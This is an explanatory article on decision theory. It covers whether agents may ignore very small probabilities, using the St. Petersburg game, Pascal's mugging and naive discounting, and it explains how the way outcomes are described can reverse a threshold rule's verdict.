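# Ignoring small probabilities, and how finely to describe a risk

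## What it means to ignore a small probability

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Its standard rule weights every possible result by its probability, however small. Since the early eighteenth century, some mathematicians and philosophers have objected that a reasonable person ignores very improbable results, and several have proposed a threshold probability below which people should ignore a possibility. The proposal matters most when very low probabilities come with very high stakes, in cases ranging from odd gambles to the risk of human extinction. An inherent difficulty is that a person can describe the same risk as one possibility or as many less probable ones, which can change whether it falls below the threshold.

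### An omelette and its probabilities

A cook is making an omelette and has one more egg, which may be rotten. If he adds it and it is fresh, he gets a large omelette; if it is rotten, he ruins the omelette. If he leaves it out, he gets a small omelette either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) uses this case to introduce the basic vocabulary. "The egg is fresh" and "the egg is rotten" are *states*, ways the world may be that don't depend on what the cook does and that determine what each option leads to. The large, small and ruined omelettes are *outcomes*. The two states form a *partition*, a division of the possibilities into parts that do not overlap and leave nothing out. A partition's *level of detail* is how finely it divides the possibilities. The cook could have used a finer partition by replacing "rotten" with "slightly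 off" and "thoroughly rotten".

A *prospect* is an option described by its possible outcomes and the probability of each. Suppose one egg in twenty is rotten. Cracking the egg is a prospect with a 0.95 probability of a large omelette and a 0.05 probability of a ruined one. Leaving it out gives a small omelette with probability 1, because the result is the same in both states, good egg and rotten egg. The probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of the states that produce it, so an outcome can be certain even if no single state is.

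To compare the two prospects the cook needs to know how much he cares about each outcome. *Utility* is a number that measures this. Say the large omelette has utility 10, the small one 6 and the ruined one 0. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but the relative sizes of the gaps are not. The *expected utility* of a prospect X is the sum, over its outcomes o, of probability times utility:

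EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

Cracking the egg has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5, against 6 for leaving it out. According to expected utility theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, so the cook should crack the egg as long as the chance that it is rotten is below 40%.

One argument for the theory appeals to the long run. An agent who faces the same gamble repeatedly will almost certainly end up with an average gain close to its expected utility. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, objects that the argument depends on which gambles come up. She imagines a devil who makes humanity the same offer some twenty million times. Each time humanity accepts, everyone on Earth suffers fifty years of agony unless a biased coin lands heads, and the probability that it ever does is one in a googolplex, a number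 too long to write out. The bliss offered for heads is so vast that accepting has the higher expected utility every time, but refusing is overwhelmingly likely to be the better policy over the whole series.

A second argument starts from axioms. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid down four conditions on preferences between prospects:

- Completeness: the agent can rank any two prospects, or is indifferent between them.
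- Transitivity: an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order as it was.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

An agent who satisfies all four axioms acts as if she were maximising the expectation of some utility function. Anyone who finds the axioms compelling therefore has a reason to maximise expected utility that does not depend on the long run.

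### When a tiny chance decides

The theory is hard to fault in the omelette example. Problems arise when utility is *unbounded*, meaning that for any outcome, there could be another that is better by any amount you like.

The oldest illustration is the St. Petersburg game, which goes back to a letter that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and then pays the player $2ⁿ, where n is the number of flips. Heads on the first flip pays $2, on the second $4, on the third $8. The expected payment is

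(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

Every term adds exactly $1, because the prize doubles each time the probability halves, so the sum is infinite. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out, the player has a 1/2 chance of winning no more than $2 and a 3/4 chance of winning no more than $4. The first ten terms cover all but 1/1,024 of the probability and add up to $10, so any value above $10 comes from outcomes with a combined probability of 1/1,024.

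An agent who maximises expected money would therefore pay any finite price to play. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking's guess that few people would pay even $25. Kosonen also notes the oddity that the agent values the game more than any prize the game could pay, since every prize is finite.

Gabriel Cramer, in 1728, and Daniel Bernoulli, in 1738, answered that an extra dollar is worth less to a person the more she already has. If the utility of money grows as its square root, one of Cramer's suggestions, the game as stated here has an expected utility of about 2.41, the same as a sure $5.83. This answer works for dollar prizes, but not for a game whose nth prize is worth 2ⁿ units of *utility*, which is how modern authors state the problem. The prizes might be happy days of life, for instance, and it is much less obvious that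 the thousandth happy day adds less than the first.

Pointing out that no casino could pay also does little to resolve the paradox. Richard Jeffrey objected on this ground that anyone who offers the game is a liar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson replied that the paradox is contagious: an agent who assigns any positive probability to the offer being genuine must assign infinite expected utility to accepting it, because any positive fraction of an infinite quantity is infinite.

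*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) shows that the problem can arise even when every number is finite. In this short dialogue, a mugger without a weapon accosts Blaise Pascal, who maximises expected utility and counts utility in happy days. The ten livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one such day to him. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises to repay the wallet in extra days of life. Pascal puts the probability that the man both has the powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would make the trade even. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal hands over the wallet, because he expects to gain 100 days in return for the one he gives up.

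Bostrom's dialogue is a friendlier version of a case that Eliezer Yudkowsky described in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to simulate and kill a number of people too large to write down. One natural reply is that bigger promises deserve less belief. Pascal makes this reply early in the dialogue, when the mugger offers to repay the wallet two thousand times over and Pascal doubts that he has that much money. But unless Pascal's confidence falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows, some promise will be large enough to persuade him. The long-run argument doesn't help either, because an agent who accepted an offer like this once a second would wait, on average, more than 300 million years for one to be honored.

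Philosophers use the term *fanaticism* for the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good. More precisely, for any probability p above zero and any finite utility u, there is a finite utility U such that getting U with probability p, and otherwise having things stay as they are, is better than getting u for certain. The view also holds that any sure harm is better than some tiny chance of a large enough harm. Expected utility theory with unbounded utility implies both claims, since any U greater than u/p is large enough. If p is 1 in 10 quadrillion and u is one happy day, U must exceed 10 quadrillion happy days, the point at which the mugger's offer went from fair to favourable. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call theories of this kind "reckless". Neither label is an argument against the view, which some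 philosophers defend.

The best-known way to avoid fanaticism without a probability threshold is to put a ceiling on utility, which the usual axioms require anyway. Ignoring small probabilities is a different remedy, and it is as old as the St. Petersburg game. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who invented the game, thought that cases of very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls".

### Naive discounting

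One of the simplest ways to turn Bernoulli's remark into a rule is what Kosonen calls *naive discounting*. The agent fixes a threshold t and treats each prospect in two steps.

1. Set aside every outcome whose probability is below t.
2. Divide the probability of each remaining outcome by the sum of the remaining probabilities.

She then works out expected utility from the new numbers and chooses the prospect with the highest total. In symbols,

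EU\*(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o) ÷ Σ p(o),

where both sums run only over outcomes with p(o) ≥ t. The division is there because the probabilities left after the first step add up to less than 1. Its effect is to give each surviving outcome the probability it would have on the supposition that one of the survivors occurs.

Suppose a gamble has three outcomes and the threshold is 1 in 500. This threshold is far higher than any serious proposal (the ones Kosonen lists range from 1 in 10,000 down to about 1 in 2 quadrillion), but it keeps the arithmetic short.

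| Outcome | Utility | Probability | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackpot | 10,000 | 0.001 | – | – |
| Modest win | 10 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5005 |
| No win | 0 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.4995 |

The ordinary expected utility is 10 + 5 + 0 = 15. Naive discounting ignores the jackpot, so the gamble is worth 0.5005 × 10, or about 5. Someone offered a sure 8 instead should take the gamble according to the first calculation and the sure 8 according to the second.

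If a disaster of utility −10,000 replaces the jackpot, ordinary expected utility drops from 15 to −5, but the discounted figure doesn't change. Neither the size nor the sign of an outcome affects the result when its probability is below the threshold. This blocks fanaticism, because for any p below t, no U is large enough to make a chance p of U better than a sure good. Probabilities at or above t still count in full, so a chance of exactly t of a sufficiently large prize still beats any sure good.

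The second step changes little in this example because the first removed only a thousandth of the total probability. It would matter a lot if many outcomes fell below the threshold. If their combined probability were 40%, dividing by the remaining 60% would raise every surviving probability by two-thirds.

The rule gives the St. Petersburg game a finite value. With t at 1 in 10,000, the agent counts only the first thirteen flips, since the first heads has a 1 in 8,192 chance of coming on the thirteenth flip and a 1 in 16,384 chance of coming on the fourteenth. She values the game at a fraction of a cent over $13. With t at 1 in 2 quadrillion, she counts fifty flips and would pay about $50, which is twice Hacking's figure but not ruinous. The rule also protects Pascal from the mugger. His probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion is below both thresholds, so he ignores the promised reward and counts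 only the loss of his wallet.

### Ignoring a possibility and ruling it out

An agent can ignore a small probability without thinking that the improbable thing cannot happen. Martin Smith gives the example of deciding whether to make a short, familiar drive. He would probably not weigh the possibility of causing a fatal accident, because he takes the risk to be too small to be worth factoring into the decision. He still regards such an accident as possible, and his degree of belief in it still fits the evidence.

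The alternative is to change the belief itself by setting the probability of the accident, or of the mugger's honesty, to zero. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* defends a version of this for very improbable outcomes when the evidence is too coarse to support a definite probability. Kosonen is wary of setting small probabilities to zero in general, at least as a way to resolve the St. Petersburg game. She thinks probabilities should respond to evidence, and that the awkward choices a probability leads to are not evidence about the world.

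Ignoring a possibility also differs in practice from giving it a probability of zero. By the ordinary rules of probability, a possibility that starts at exactly zero stays at zero whatever the agent learns. But a driver who merely ignores the risk of an accident can hear the brakes grinding, raise her estimate past the threshold, and stop the car.

Step 2 of naive discounting produces new probabilities without changing the agent's beliefs. Kosonen notes that the agent may ignore different events for different prospects. For example, an agent comparing a flight with a train journey may ignore a crash when she evaluates the flight and a derailment when she evaluates the train. She uses each set of rescaled probabilities to evaluate only one prospect, and she still believes that both accidents have some small probability.

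The threshold applies to outcomes, not states, and an outcome can be much more probable than any state that leads to it. In one example, a raffle has 10,000 tickets, of which one wins a car and every other wins a mug. Drawing a particular ticket is a state with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Winning a mug is an outcome with a probability of 9,999 in 10,000, so with t at 1 in 1,000, naive discounting keeps the mug and drops the car. But if each mug has a different number printed on it, and each number counts as a different outcome, then every outcome falls below the threshold and step 2 divides by zero. The definition of naive discounting does not specify whether the raffle has two outcomes or ten thousand.

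## The case for a threshold

The idea of a negligible probability is older than the St. Petersburg game, and it comes partly from the law. James Bernoulli, Nicolaus's uncle, called a thing "morally certain" if its probability is so close to 1 that nobody can perceive the difference, and "morally impossible" if its probability is equally close to 0. In *Ars Conjectandi*, published in 1713, he asked magistrates to set the level for moral certainty, perhaps at 99/100 or 999/1,000, so that judges would have a fixed standard. Scientists also have to decide which small chances of error to disregard, because no finite number of observations makes a conclusion completely certain.

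Later defenders have argued for a threshold in several ways, and it isn't always obvious how much their arguments would permit an agent to ignore. Naive discounting requires that she may ignore every sufficiently improbable outcome, however many there are, but an argument may support only the weaker conclusion that she may ignore a small total amount of probability.

### Nicolaus Bernoulli's two calculations

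Nicolaus set out his reasoning in a July 1728 letter to Gabriel Cramer, translated in Neugebauer's *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*. Cramer had said that no sensible person would pay 20 écus for the game, and had explained this by the small extra pleasure that enormous sums bring. Nicolaus thought the real reason was that ordinary people see they will almost certainly lose most of their stake, and don't let a very small chance of a great sum outweigh that. They don't consider how much they would enjoy their hundredth million. Four years later, in a letter to his cousin Daniel, he also objected that a theory of one player's pleasure cannot determine what one player owes the other for the game to be fair.

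The prizes in his version are half those of the modern game: 1 écu for heads on the first flip, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. He supposes that the man who refuses to pay 20 écus regards winning more than 20 as impossible. The smallest prize above 20 is 32. Nicolaus then calculates in two ways.

- He adds up the probabilities of all the prizes from 32 écus upwards: 1/64 + 1/128 + 1/256 + … = 1/32. The man therefore counts a total probability of 1/32 as nothing.
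- He takes the prizes one at a time. Each prize from 32 écus upwards has a probability below 1/32, and the man ignores each of them for that reason.

Both calculations keep the five prizes from 1 to 16 écus. Each prize contributes half an écu, so the game is worth 2.5 écus. Nicolaus told Cramer that he did not know which way of reasoning was more just.

He did not need to decide whether the limit applied to single outcomes or to their total probability, because each outcome in the game is half as probable as the one before. All the outcomes after a given flip therefore have the same combined probability as that flip's own outcome. Most gambles are not like this. In a lottery with a million different and equally likely prizes, a limit of 1/32 on single outcomes removes every prize, while a limit of 1/32 on the total removes at most 31,250 of them.

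The argument is also circular if it is meant to justify refusing to pay 20 écus. Nicolaus derives the threshold from the fact that a sensible man won't pay that much, so he cannot then use the threshold to show that the man is right. He also admits that any exact limit looks arbitrary, since there is no obvious reason why a probability of 1/100 should count as nothing if 1/99 does not.

His account describes people's behaviour rather well. Neugebauer asked experimental subjects what they would pay for shortened versions of the game with different maximum prizes. Their offers did not change when the game could run past six tails, and he concludes that people neglect outcomes with a probability of 1/64 or less. But in his versions each outcome was still half as likely as the one before, so the offers fit equally well with people neglecting all the unlikely outcomes as a group or neglecting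 each one separately.

### Risks that people live with

In 1777, the Comte de Buffon, a French naturalist, published an argument that people may disregard any probability of 1 in 10,000 or less. He based it on the mortality tables of his day, which put the odds against a 56-year-old man dying within the next twenty-four hours at a little over 10,000 to 1. Buffon observed that a man of that age who believes himself healthy gives the possibility no thought.

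He then argued that the threshold should be higher for money. Nothing frightens people as much as death, so if they can ignore a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they can ignore a larger chance of missing a prize. He set the threshold for money at about 1 in 1,000 and disregarded any St. Petersburg prize less probable than 1 in 1,024. He also had a child play the game 2,048 times. The winnings averaged 4.9 ducats in the version with the smaller prizes, and Buffon thought five a fair price.

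The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Buffon infers what people ought to do from what they do, which requires the further premise that people's everyday reactions to risk are rational. A simpler explanation of the man's calm is that he can do very little about the risk of dying today, so worrying about it would only spoil the day. People do take precautions that take little effort, such as fastening a seat belt for a short drive, even though the chance of a fatal crash on such a drive is far below 1 in 10,000.

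Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't support a single threshold for everything. Buffon's threshold depends on how much is at stake, and by his reasoning a loss that people dread more than their own death would need a threshold below 1 in 10,000. His figure of about 1 in 10,000 is also a total, covering death from strokes, falls, fevers and every other cause, at any hour of the day. Nothing in the example suggests that a man who ignores this total could still ignore the causes together if there were a thousand of them, each with that probability.

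Daniel Bernoulli is famous for the rival solution, but he approved of Buffon's idea in a letter of 1762. He asked only for a more cautious threshold, 1 in 100,000.

The Marquis de Condorcet, whose 1785 treatise dealt with the decisions of courts and assemblies, objected to treating small probabilities as equal to zero, as Neugebauer notes. Condorcet's own figure, 1 in 144,768, is the difference between two risks. He put a man's chance of dying of a sudden illness in a given week at 1 in 30,160 at the age of 37 and 1 in 24,960 at the age of 47. Subtracting one from the other gives

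1/24,960 − 1/30,160 = 1/144,768.

A man of 47 doesn't feel less safe from week to week than he did at 37, so Condorcet took the difference between his risks of dying at the two ages to be an amount of extra danger that people accept without noticing. He wanted a standard for how small the risk of a wrongful conviction should be, and a difference is a sensible thing to measure for that purpose. But the difference is weak support for naive discounting. Even if a person doesn't notice a small addition to a risk, it doesn't follow that she may ignore a risk of that size on its own. Condorcet's two risks, like Buffon's, are also totals over many ways of dying.

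### Staking one's remaining days

The philosopher Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) argues for a threshold without appealing to what people usually do. Monton argues that someone who maximises expected utility will in some situations needlessly end up poor and close to death. He proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, however large the stakes.

To show that the problem is not about money, he uses a gamble with one's remaining days of life. A person with forty good years left, or about 14,600 days, can exchange them all for one play of a St. Petersburg game that pays 2ⁿ happy days. The expected number of days is infinite, so if she values every day equally and maximises expected utility, she accepts. She then has a 3/4 chance of living at most four more days. She comes out ahead only if the first thirteen flips all land tails, a 1 in 8,192 chance.

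Most people would think her foolish, and diminishing value doesn't easily explain why, since happy days don't obviously lose value as money does. The example is a good argument against maximising expected days of life, but it less clearly favours a threshold over the alternatives, since a ceiling on utility would also lead her to refuse. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of fifty tails in a row. It rules out the exchange by making the game worth only about 50 days. But suppose someone offers her a 1 in a quadrillion chance of living for 100 quintillion days, and immediate death otherwise. That probability is above the threshold, so it counts in full. The offer is worth 100,000 expected days, and under the rule she should give up her 14,600 days for it. Anyone who found the original exchange foolish will find this one much worse.

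Monton could reply that such a person should use a higher threshold. He regards the threshold as subjective within reason: people may differ in how small a probability has to be before they ignore it, much as they differ in their taste for risk. He therefore doesn't have to defend an exact number. But he does have to limit how high a threshold can be, since a person with a threshold of 1 in 5 would ignore the 1 in 6 chance of dying at Russian roulette and could play it for a small sum. A personal threshold is also little help to a regulator, who needs a cut-off that applies to everyone.

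The St. Petersburg game itself gives almost no guidance on where to put the threshold. In the dollar version, each flip the agent counts adds about $1 to the price she will pay. The table includes the threshold the mathematician Jean d'Alembert proposed in 1764.

| Proposer | Probabilities to ignore | Flips counted |
|---|---|---|
| Nicolaus Bernoulli | 1 in 64 or less | 5 |
| D'Alembert | 1 in 128 or less | 6 |
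| Buffon, for money | below 1 in 1,024 | 10 |
| Buffon, in general | 1 in 10,000 or less | 13 |
| Daniel Bernoulli | below 1 in 100,000 | 16 |
| Condorcet's figure | below 1 in 144,768 | 17 |
| Monton | below about 1 in 2 quadrillion | 50 |

The highest threshold in the table is about thirty trillion times the lowest, but the prices range only from about $5 to about $50. Someone who just wants to avoid paying a fortune for the game could choose any of these thresholds.

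Monton's gamble, like Buffon's example, is persuasive because a total probability is small. The exchange looks foolish because the player's total chance of coming out ahead is 1 in 8,192. Suppose instead that a player draws from 10 quadrillion numbered tickets. Half of them win a very long life, each of a slightly different length, and the other half bring immediate death. Each winning outcome has a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion, well below Monton's threshold. Applying the threshold to single outcomes would therefore mean ignoring every win and treating death as certain. Yet the player has an even chance of a very long life, and a person with only a few weeks left might reasonably accept the gamble.

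### Finite precision

Nicholas J. J. Smith (not the Martin Smith of the driving example) bases his case for a threshold on the limits of precision in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014). Under decision theory, agents should already ignore outcomes with a probability of exactly zero. Smith thinks a norm that names an exact number must allow some tolerance, because "infinite precision cannot be required" of anyone. A cook whose recipe calls for an oven at 180 degrees doesn't need to set it to 180.000. Probabilities cannot be negative, so a tolerance around zero runs from zero up to some small positive number, ε.

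According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith concludes from this that for any lottery in any decision problem that any agent faces, there is some ε above zero such that the agent need not consider outcomes less probable than ε. His method, Truncation, drops those outcomes and rescales the rest, much as naive discounting does. Rethink Priorities also appeals to a lack of precision, but in the evidence behind a probability. Smith's argument would apply even when the probabilities are known exactly, as with a fair coin.

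He developed the method for the *Pasadena game*, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004. Someone again flips a fair coin until it lands heads, on flip n. If n is odd, the player wins 2ⁿ/n units of utility. If n is even, she has to pay 2ⁿ/n units. Multiplying each payoff by its probability, 1/2ⁿ, gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

In this order the sum converges to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. But the same terms in another order give another answer. If two negative terms follow each positive one,

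1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …,

the sum is half as large, about 0.35. Bernhard Riemann proved that a series of this kind can be rearranged to reach any number at all, or to grow without limit in either direction.

Nover and Hájek argue that the expected utility needn't be summed in the order of the flips. In their story, the organisers write each payoff on a card, drop the cards and stack them in a new order. The game hasn't changed, since the player still gets the same payoff for each result. The game therefore has no determinate expected utility, whereas the expected utility of the St. Petersburg game is infinite. Expected utility theory can't even explain why the Pasadena game is worse than the *Altadena game*, in which every payoff is one unit higher.

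Truncation answers both problems. With ε at 1 in 10,000, thirteen outcomes remain, and a sum of thirteen terms is the same in any order. The Pasadena game is then worth about 0.73, and the Altadena game exactly one unit more. These values depend on ε, though. If ε is lowered just enough to include the fourteenth outcome, the Pasadena game's value drops to about 0.66. As ε shrinks further, the value approaches 0.69, because dropping the least probable outcomes first has the same effect as adding the terms in the order of the flips.

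Many decision theorists assume that the value of a gamble depends only on the values of its outcomes and their probabilities, a condition that Smith calls evaluative compositionality. Under Truncation, it can also depend on the choice of ε. Smith accepts this violation of the condition, but argues that it is limited and that his solution is better than the alternatives.

His principle is weaker than naive discounting because it says that an agent *may* ignore very improbable outcomes, not that she must. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this leaves the St. Petersburg problem partly unsolved, since an agent who counts every outcome and pays a fortune to play doesn't violate the principle. The permission is more useful in the Pasadena game, where the agent otherwise has no expected value to act on.

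The principle also lets ε vary from one lottery to the next. Any gamble with finitely many outcomes can therefore satisfy it with an ε smaller than the probability of the least likely outcome, which removes nothing. Pascal's encounter with the mugger is such a gamble, so the principle alone doesn't imply that a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion is small enough to ignore.

Smith has a good reason for not fixing one ε for all lotteries. A fixed ε would allow an agent to ignore half a million separate outcomes with a probability of one in a million each, which together have a probability of one half. Smith and Monton both extend this concern to repeated choices, which they would have the agent assess together. The same worry applies to the argument from tolerance. A customer who allows a carpenter to be a millimetre out on each board has not agreed to an error of half a metre over five hundred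 boards. Ignoring outcomes with zero probability is harmless because any number of zeros add up to zero, but small positive probabilities can add up to a large one.

Finite precision therefore supports keeping the *total* error small, which an agent can do by varying ε. In any lottery whose outcomes can be listed, the combined probability of the outcomes with probabilities below ε shrinks towards zero as ε does. An agent who is willing to neglect one part in a million overall can therefore always find a suitable ε, though it will often be far below any threshold she would have chosen in advance. In the raffle with 10,000 differently numbered prizes, she has to set ε no higher than 1 in 10,000, so she ignores none of the outcomes.

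## How the verdict changes with the description

The raffle with numbered mugs is an example of what Kosonen calls the *outcome individuation problem*. To individuate outcomes is to decide which possibilities count as one outcome and which count as several. Kosonen writes, "If we individuate outcomes with too much detail, all outcomes have negligible probabilities." She then asks whether there is a privileged way of individuating outcomes, one better justified than the others, that avoids this.

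Kosonen cites an earlier discussion in a 2020 working paper by Beckstead and Thomas, in which the devil offers one year of happy life to someone who ignores probabilities below one in a billion. She can treat the offer as a single payoff with a probability of 1, or as a trillion slightly different payoffs, each with a probability below her threshold. Beckstead and Thomas object that, insofar as the rule makes sense at all, it makes the choice between these descriptions matter a lot, which they find implausible.

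In the version that Beckstead and Thomas published in 2023, the devil offers ten years of happy life with a probability of 1/2. If "ten years of happy life" is one payoff, the agent should accept under the rule. But ten years can go in a great many slightly different ways, and if each way is a separate payoff, each is too improbable to count. The only outcome left is getting nothing, so accepting is worth no more than declining, and under the rule she should be indifferent. This is a better example than the first one because she gets a definite answer that is clearly wrong. When every outcome falls below the threshold, the calculation breaks down and the agent can see that something is wrong.

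Monton suggests adding a principle that breaks ties in favour of an option that might turn out better and can't turn out worse. Under this principle, the person should accept the devil's offer. Beckstead and Thomas reply that it doesn't help when one prospect is *almost* sure to be at least as good as the other. Suppose she gets a mild headache if she doesn't get the ten years. If she describes the good years finely and the headache coarsely, the offer amounts to getting a headache for sure. There is then no tie to break, and under the rule she should turn down an even chance of ten happy years.

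### One loss in four parts

A lottery with small numbers shows the effect more precisely. Let t be 1%. The lottery has a 2% chance of losing 1,000 units of utility and a 98% chance of gaining 10. Refusing to play is worth 0. Both outcomes are above the threshold, so naive discounting agrees with ordinary expected utility:

0.02 × (−1,000) + 0.98 × 10 = −20 + 9.8 = −10.2

The agent should refuse. She then looks into the loss more closely and finds that it could be 998, 999, 1,001 or 1,002, each with a probability of 0.5%.

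| | Loss as one outcome | Loss as four outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each loss | 2% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary expected utility | −10.2 | −10.2 |
| Value under naive discounting | −10.2 | 10 |
| Advice from naive discounting | Refuse | Accept |

The four losses average 1,000, so the ordinary expected utility stays the same. Naive discounting drops all four and rescales the remaining 98% to 100%, so it treats the gain of 10 as certain.

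The agent has a 1 in 50 chance of a heavy loss under either description. The finer one makes a real distinction, because she would rather lose 998 than 1,002. If 1,000 was only an average of the four figures, the finer description is also more accurate. Learning more about the risk has led to her getting worse advice.

Splitting can also change the verdict when the unlikely outcome is a gain. A gamble with a 2% chance of winning about 1,000 and a 98% chance of losing 10 has an expected utility of 10.2. Under the rule, the gamble is acceptable if the win is described as one outcome, but not if it is split into four.

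### Why splitting doesn't affect expected utility

Suppose an outcome has probability p and utility u, and someone divides it into n parts that all have utility u. Call their probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. The parts don't overlap and together they make up the original outcome, so their probabilities add up to p. Their contribution to expected utility is

p₁u + p₂u + … + pₙu = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)u = pu,

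which is what the undivided outcome contributed. The other outcomes haven't changed, so neither has the total. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, an MPhil thesis, gives the same explanation of why the orthodox theory escapes the problem: the probabilities have the same sum however one divides them. The parts don't even need to have equal utilities, as long as their average, weighted by probability, is u. The four losses in the lottery meet this condition.

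Naive discounting replaces each probability p with a weight w(p), which equals p if p is at least t and 0 otherwise. The proof requires the weights of the parts to add up to the weight of the whole, but they often don't. Any outcome with a probability p of at least t can be divided into n equally likely parts, where n is greater than p/t. Each part then has a probability of p/n, which is less than t, so every part has a weight of 0, although the undivided outcome had a weight of p. For the 2% loss, p/t is 2, so the division needs at least three parts, because each of two parts would have a probability of exactly 1% and would still count. Rescaling doesn't correct the error, since it only redistributes the lost weight among the remaining outcomes.

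The same problem arises if the weights shrink smoothly as probabilities get small, instead of dropping suddenly at t. Splitting an outcome leaves the total weight unchanged only if w(p + q) = w(p) + w(q) for all probabilities p and q that add up to no more than 1. Half of a probability must then have half the weight, a third of it must have a third of the weight, and so on. If no weight is negative, the only weights that satisfy this are proportional to the probabilities, and an agent who uses them is maximising expected utility. So if an outcome's weight depends only on its own probability, and small probabilities get less than their proportional share, the advice will depend on how finely the agent divides the outcomes.

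### How much the rule can ignore

The rule can ignore far more than a 2% risk. Suppose a lottery has a 99% chance of losing about 1,000 and a 1% chance of gaining 10. If the loss could take a hundred slightly different forms, each with a probability of 0.99%, the rule ignores all of them. The gain is kept because its probability is exactly at the 1% threshold, and rescaling raises that probability to 100%. Naive discounting therefore values the lottery at 10 and recommends playing, even though its expected utility is −989.9.

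Barrington points out that however risky an act is, enough divisions will put every part of the risk below the threshold. The rule can therefore ignore a total probability as high as 1. If at least one outcome has to remain for the calculation to work, the maximum is 1 − t, where t is the threshold. Oddly, a lower, more cautious threshold raises this maximum. With a threshold of 1%, the rule can ignore 99% of the probability, and with Monton's threshold it can ignore all but about one part in 2 quadrillion.

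A lower threshold requires more divisions, but these are easy to supply. Suppose an agent faces a 1/2 chance of disaster and includes the results of unrelated coin tosses in her description of it. Each toss splits every outcome into two, each half as probable. After fifty tosses, each version of the disaster has a probability of about 1 in 2.25 quadrillion, which is below Monton's threshold. If he halved his threshold, one more toss would bring each version below it again.

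An agent could refuse to distinguish outcomes that differ only in coin tosses that make no difference to her. But a disaster has many details that she does care about, if only slightly, such as how long it lasts and exactly whom it harms. She could divide even a risk of human extinction this way, for instance by date and time.

### Boris and Doris

Each example so far involves one situation with two descriptions. A defender of the rule could accept all of these examples and conclude only that agents need to agree on the right description. Barrington offers a case to which this reply is not supposed to apply.

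Boris and Doris are military commanders on opposite sides, and both have an absolute duty not to kill civilians. Each wants to test a missile of the same design. A successful test is worth 10 units of utility, but each missile has a 0.004 chance of malfunctioning and hitting a nearby building. Boris's missile could hit only one building, which contains 100 civilians. Doris's could hit either of two buildings, with a probability of 0.002 each. One contains 99 civilians and the other 101.

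The threshold is 0.003. Boris has to count the malfunction, so he is not allowed to fire. Doris faces two different disasters, each below the threshold, so she ignores both and is allowed to fire. The expected number of deaths is 0.4 in either case.

Barrington points out that this isn't strictly a problem about redescription, because there are two different situations and each commander has described their own correctly. He thinks this makes the case worse, since "it cannot be avoided by privileging one partition over another". Doris needs the finer description because her missile could come down in two places, and the number of deaths would differ between them. Even if all agents used the description that suits their own situation, Boris and Doris would get opposite advice.

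The result looks even stranger when moving one person changes the verdict. Suppose Doris's two buildings contain 100 people each, and she counts "the missile kills 100 people" as one outcome. Its probability is 0.004, so the rule forbids her to fire. If one person then crosses the road from one building to the other, the possible death tolls become 99 and 101, each with a probability of 0.002, and the rule permits the launch.

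Barrington weakens his own example by modelling the duty with a utility of minus infinity for any killing of civilians, which makes 99 deaths and 101 deaths equally bad. If agents counted equally bad outcomes as one, Doris would face a single disaster with a probability of 0.004, and she would have to hold her fire too. Finite utilities avoid this problem. If each death has a utility of −100, both launches have an expected utility of −30.04. Under naive discounting, Boris's launch is worth −30.04 and Doris's is worth 10, and her two disasters are no longer equally bad, so agents can't merge them on that ground.

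A defender could still merge them by using broader categories, such as "about a hundred deaths", which would treat Boris and Doris alike. That helps in this case, but broad categories also have boundaries. If agents round death tolls to the nearest hundred, a commander whose missile might hit a building with 149 people or one with 151 faces two outcomes, while a commander whose missile might hit a building with 150 faces only one. The same problem arises with different numbers, which supports Barrington's view that choosing a partition isn't enough to solve it.

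He states his criticism in terms of ignoring improbable *states*, whereas naive discounting ignores improbable *outcomes*. The difference doesn't matter here, because each way the missile might behave leads to a different outcome if the commander fires it.

### Letting the threshold move

Another response is to change the threshold along with the description. Doris has divided the malfunction into two parts, so perhaps her threshold should be half of Boris's, or 0.0015. She would then have to count both disasters, and neither commander could fire.

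Barrington answers with a third commander, Morris, whose missile is slightly safer, with a malfunction probability of, say, 0.0029. This is below 0.003, so Morris may fire. But if a safe launch would also win him one of 1,000 equally likely prizes, all of different value, the safe launch becomes 1,000 outcomes, each with a probability of about 0.001. At the original threshold, the rule then ignores every possible outcome of firing.

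Morris therefore has to lower his threshold far enough to count the prizes. But the malfunction is nearly three times as probable as any one prize, so he then has to count it too, which means he isn't permitted to fire. Adding the prizes has made a permissible launch impermissible, even though they could only make it more attractive.

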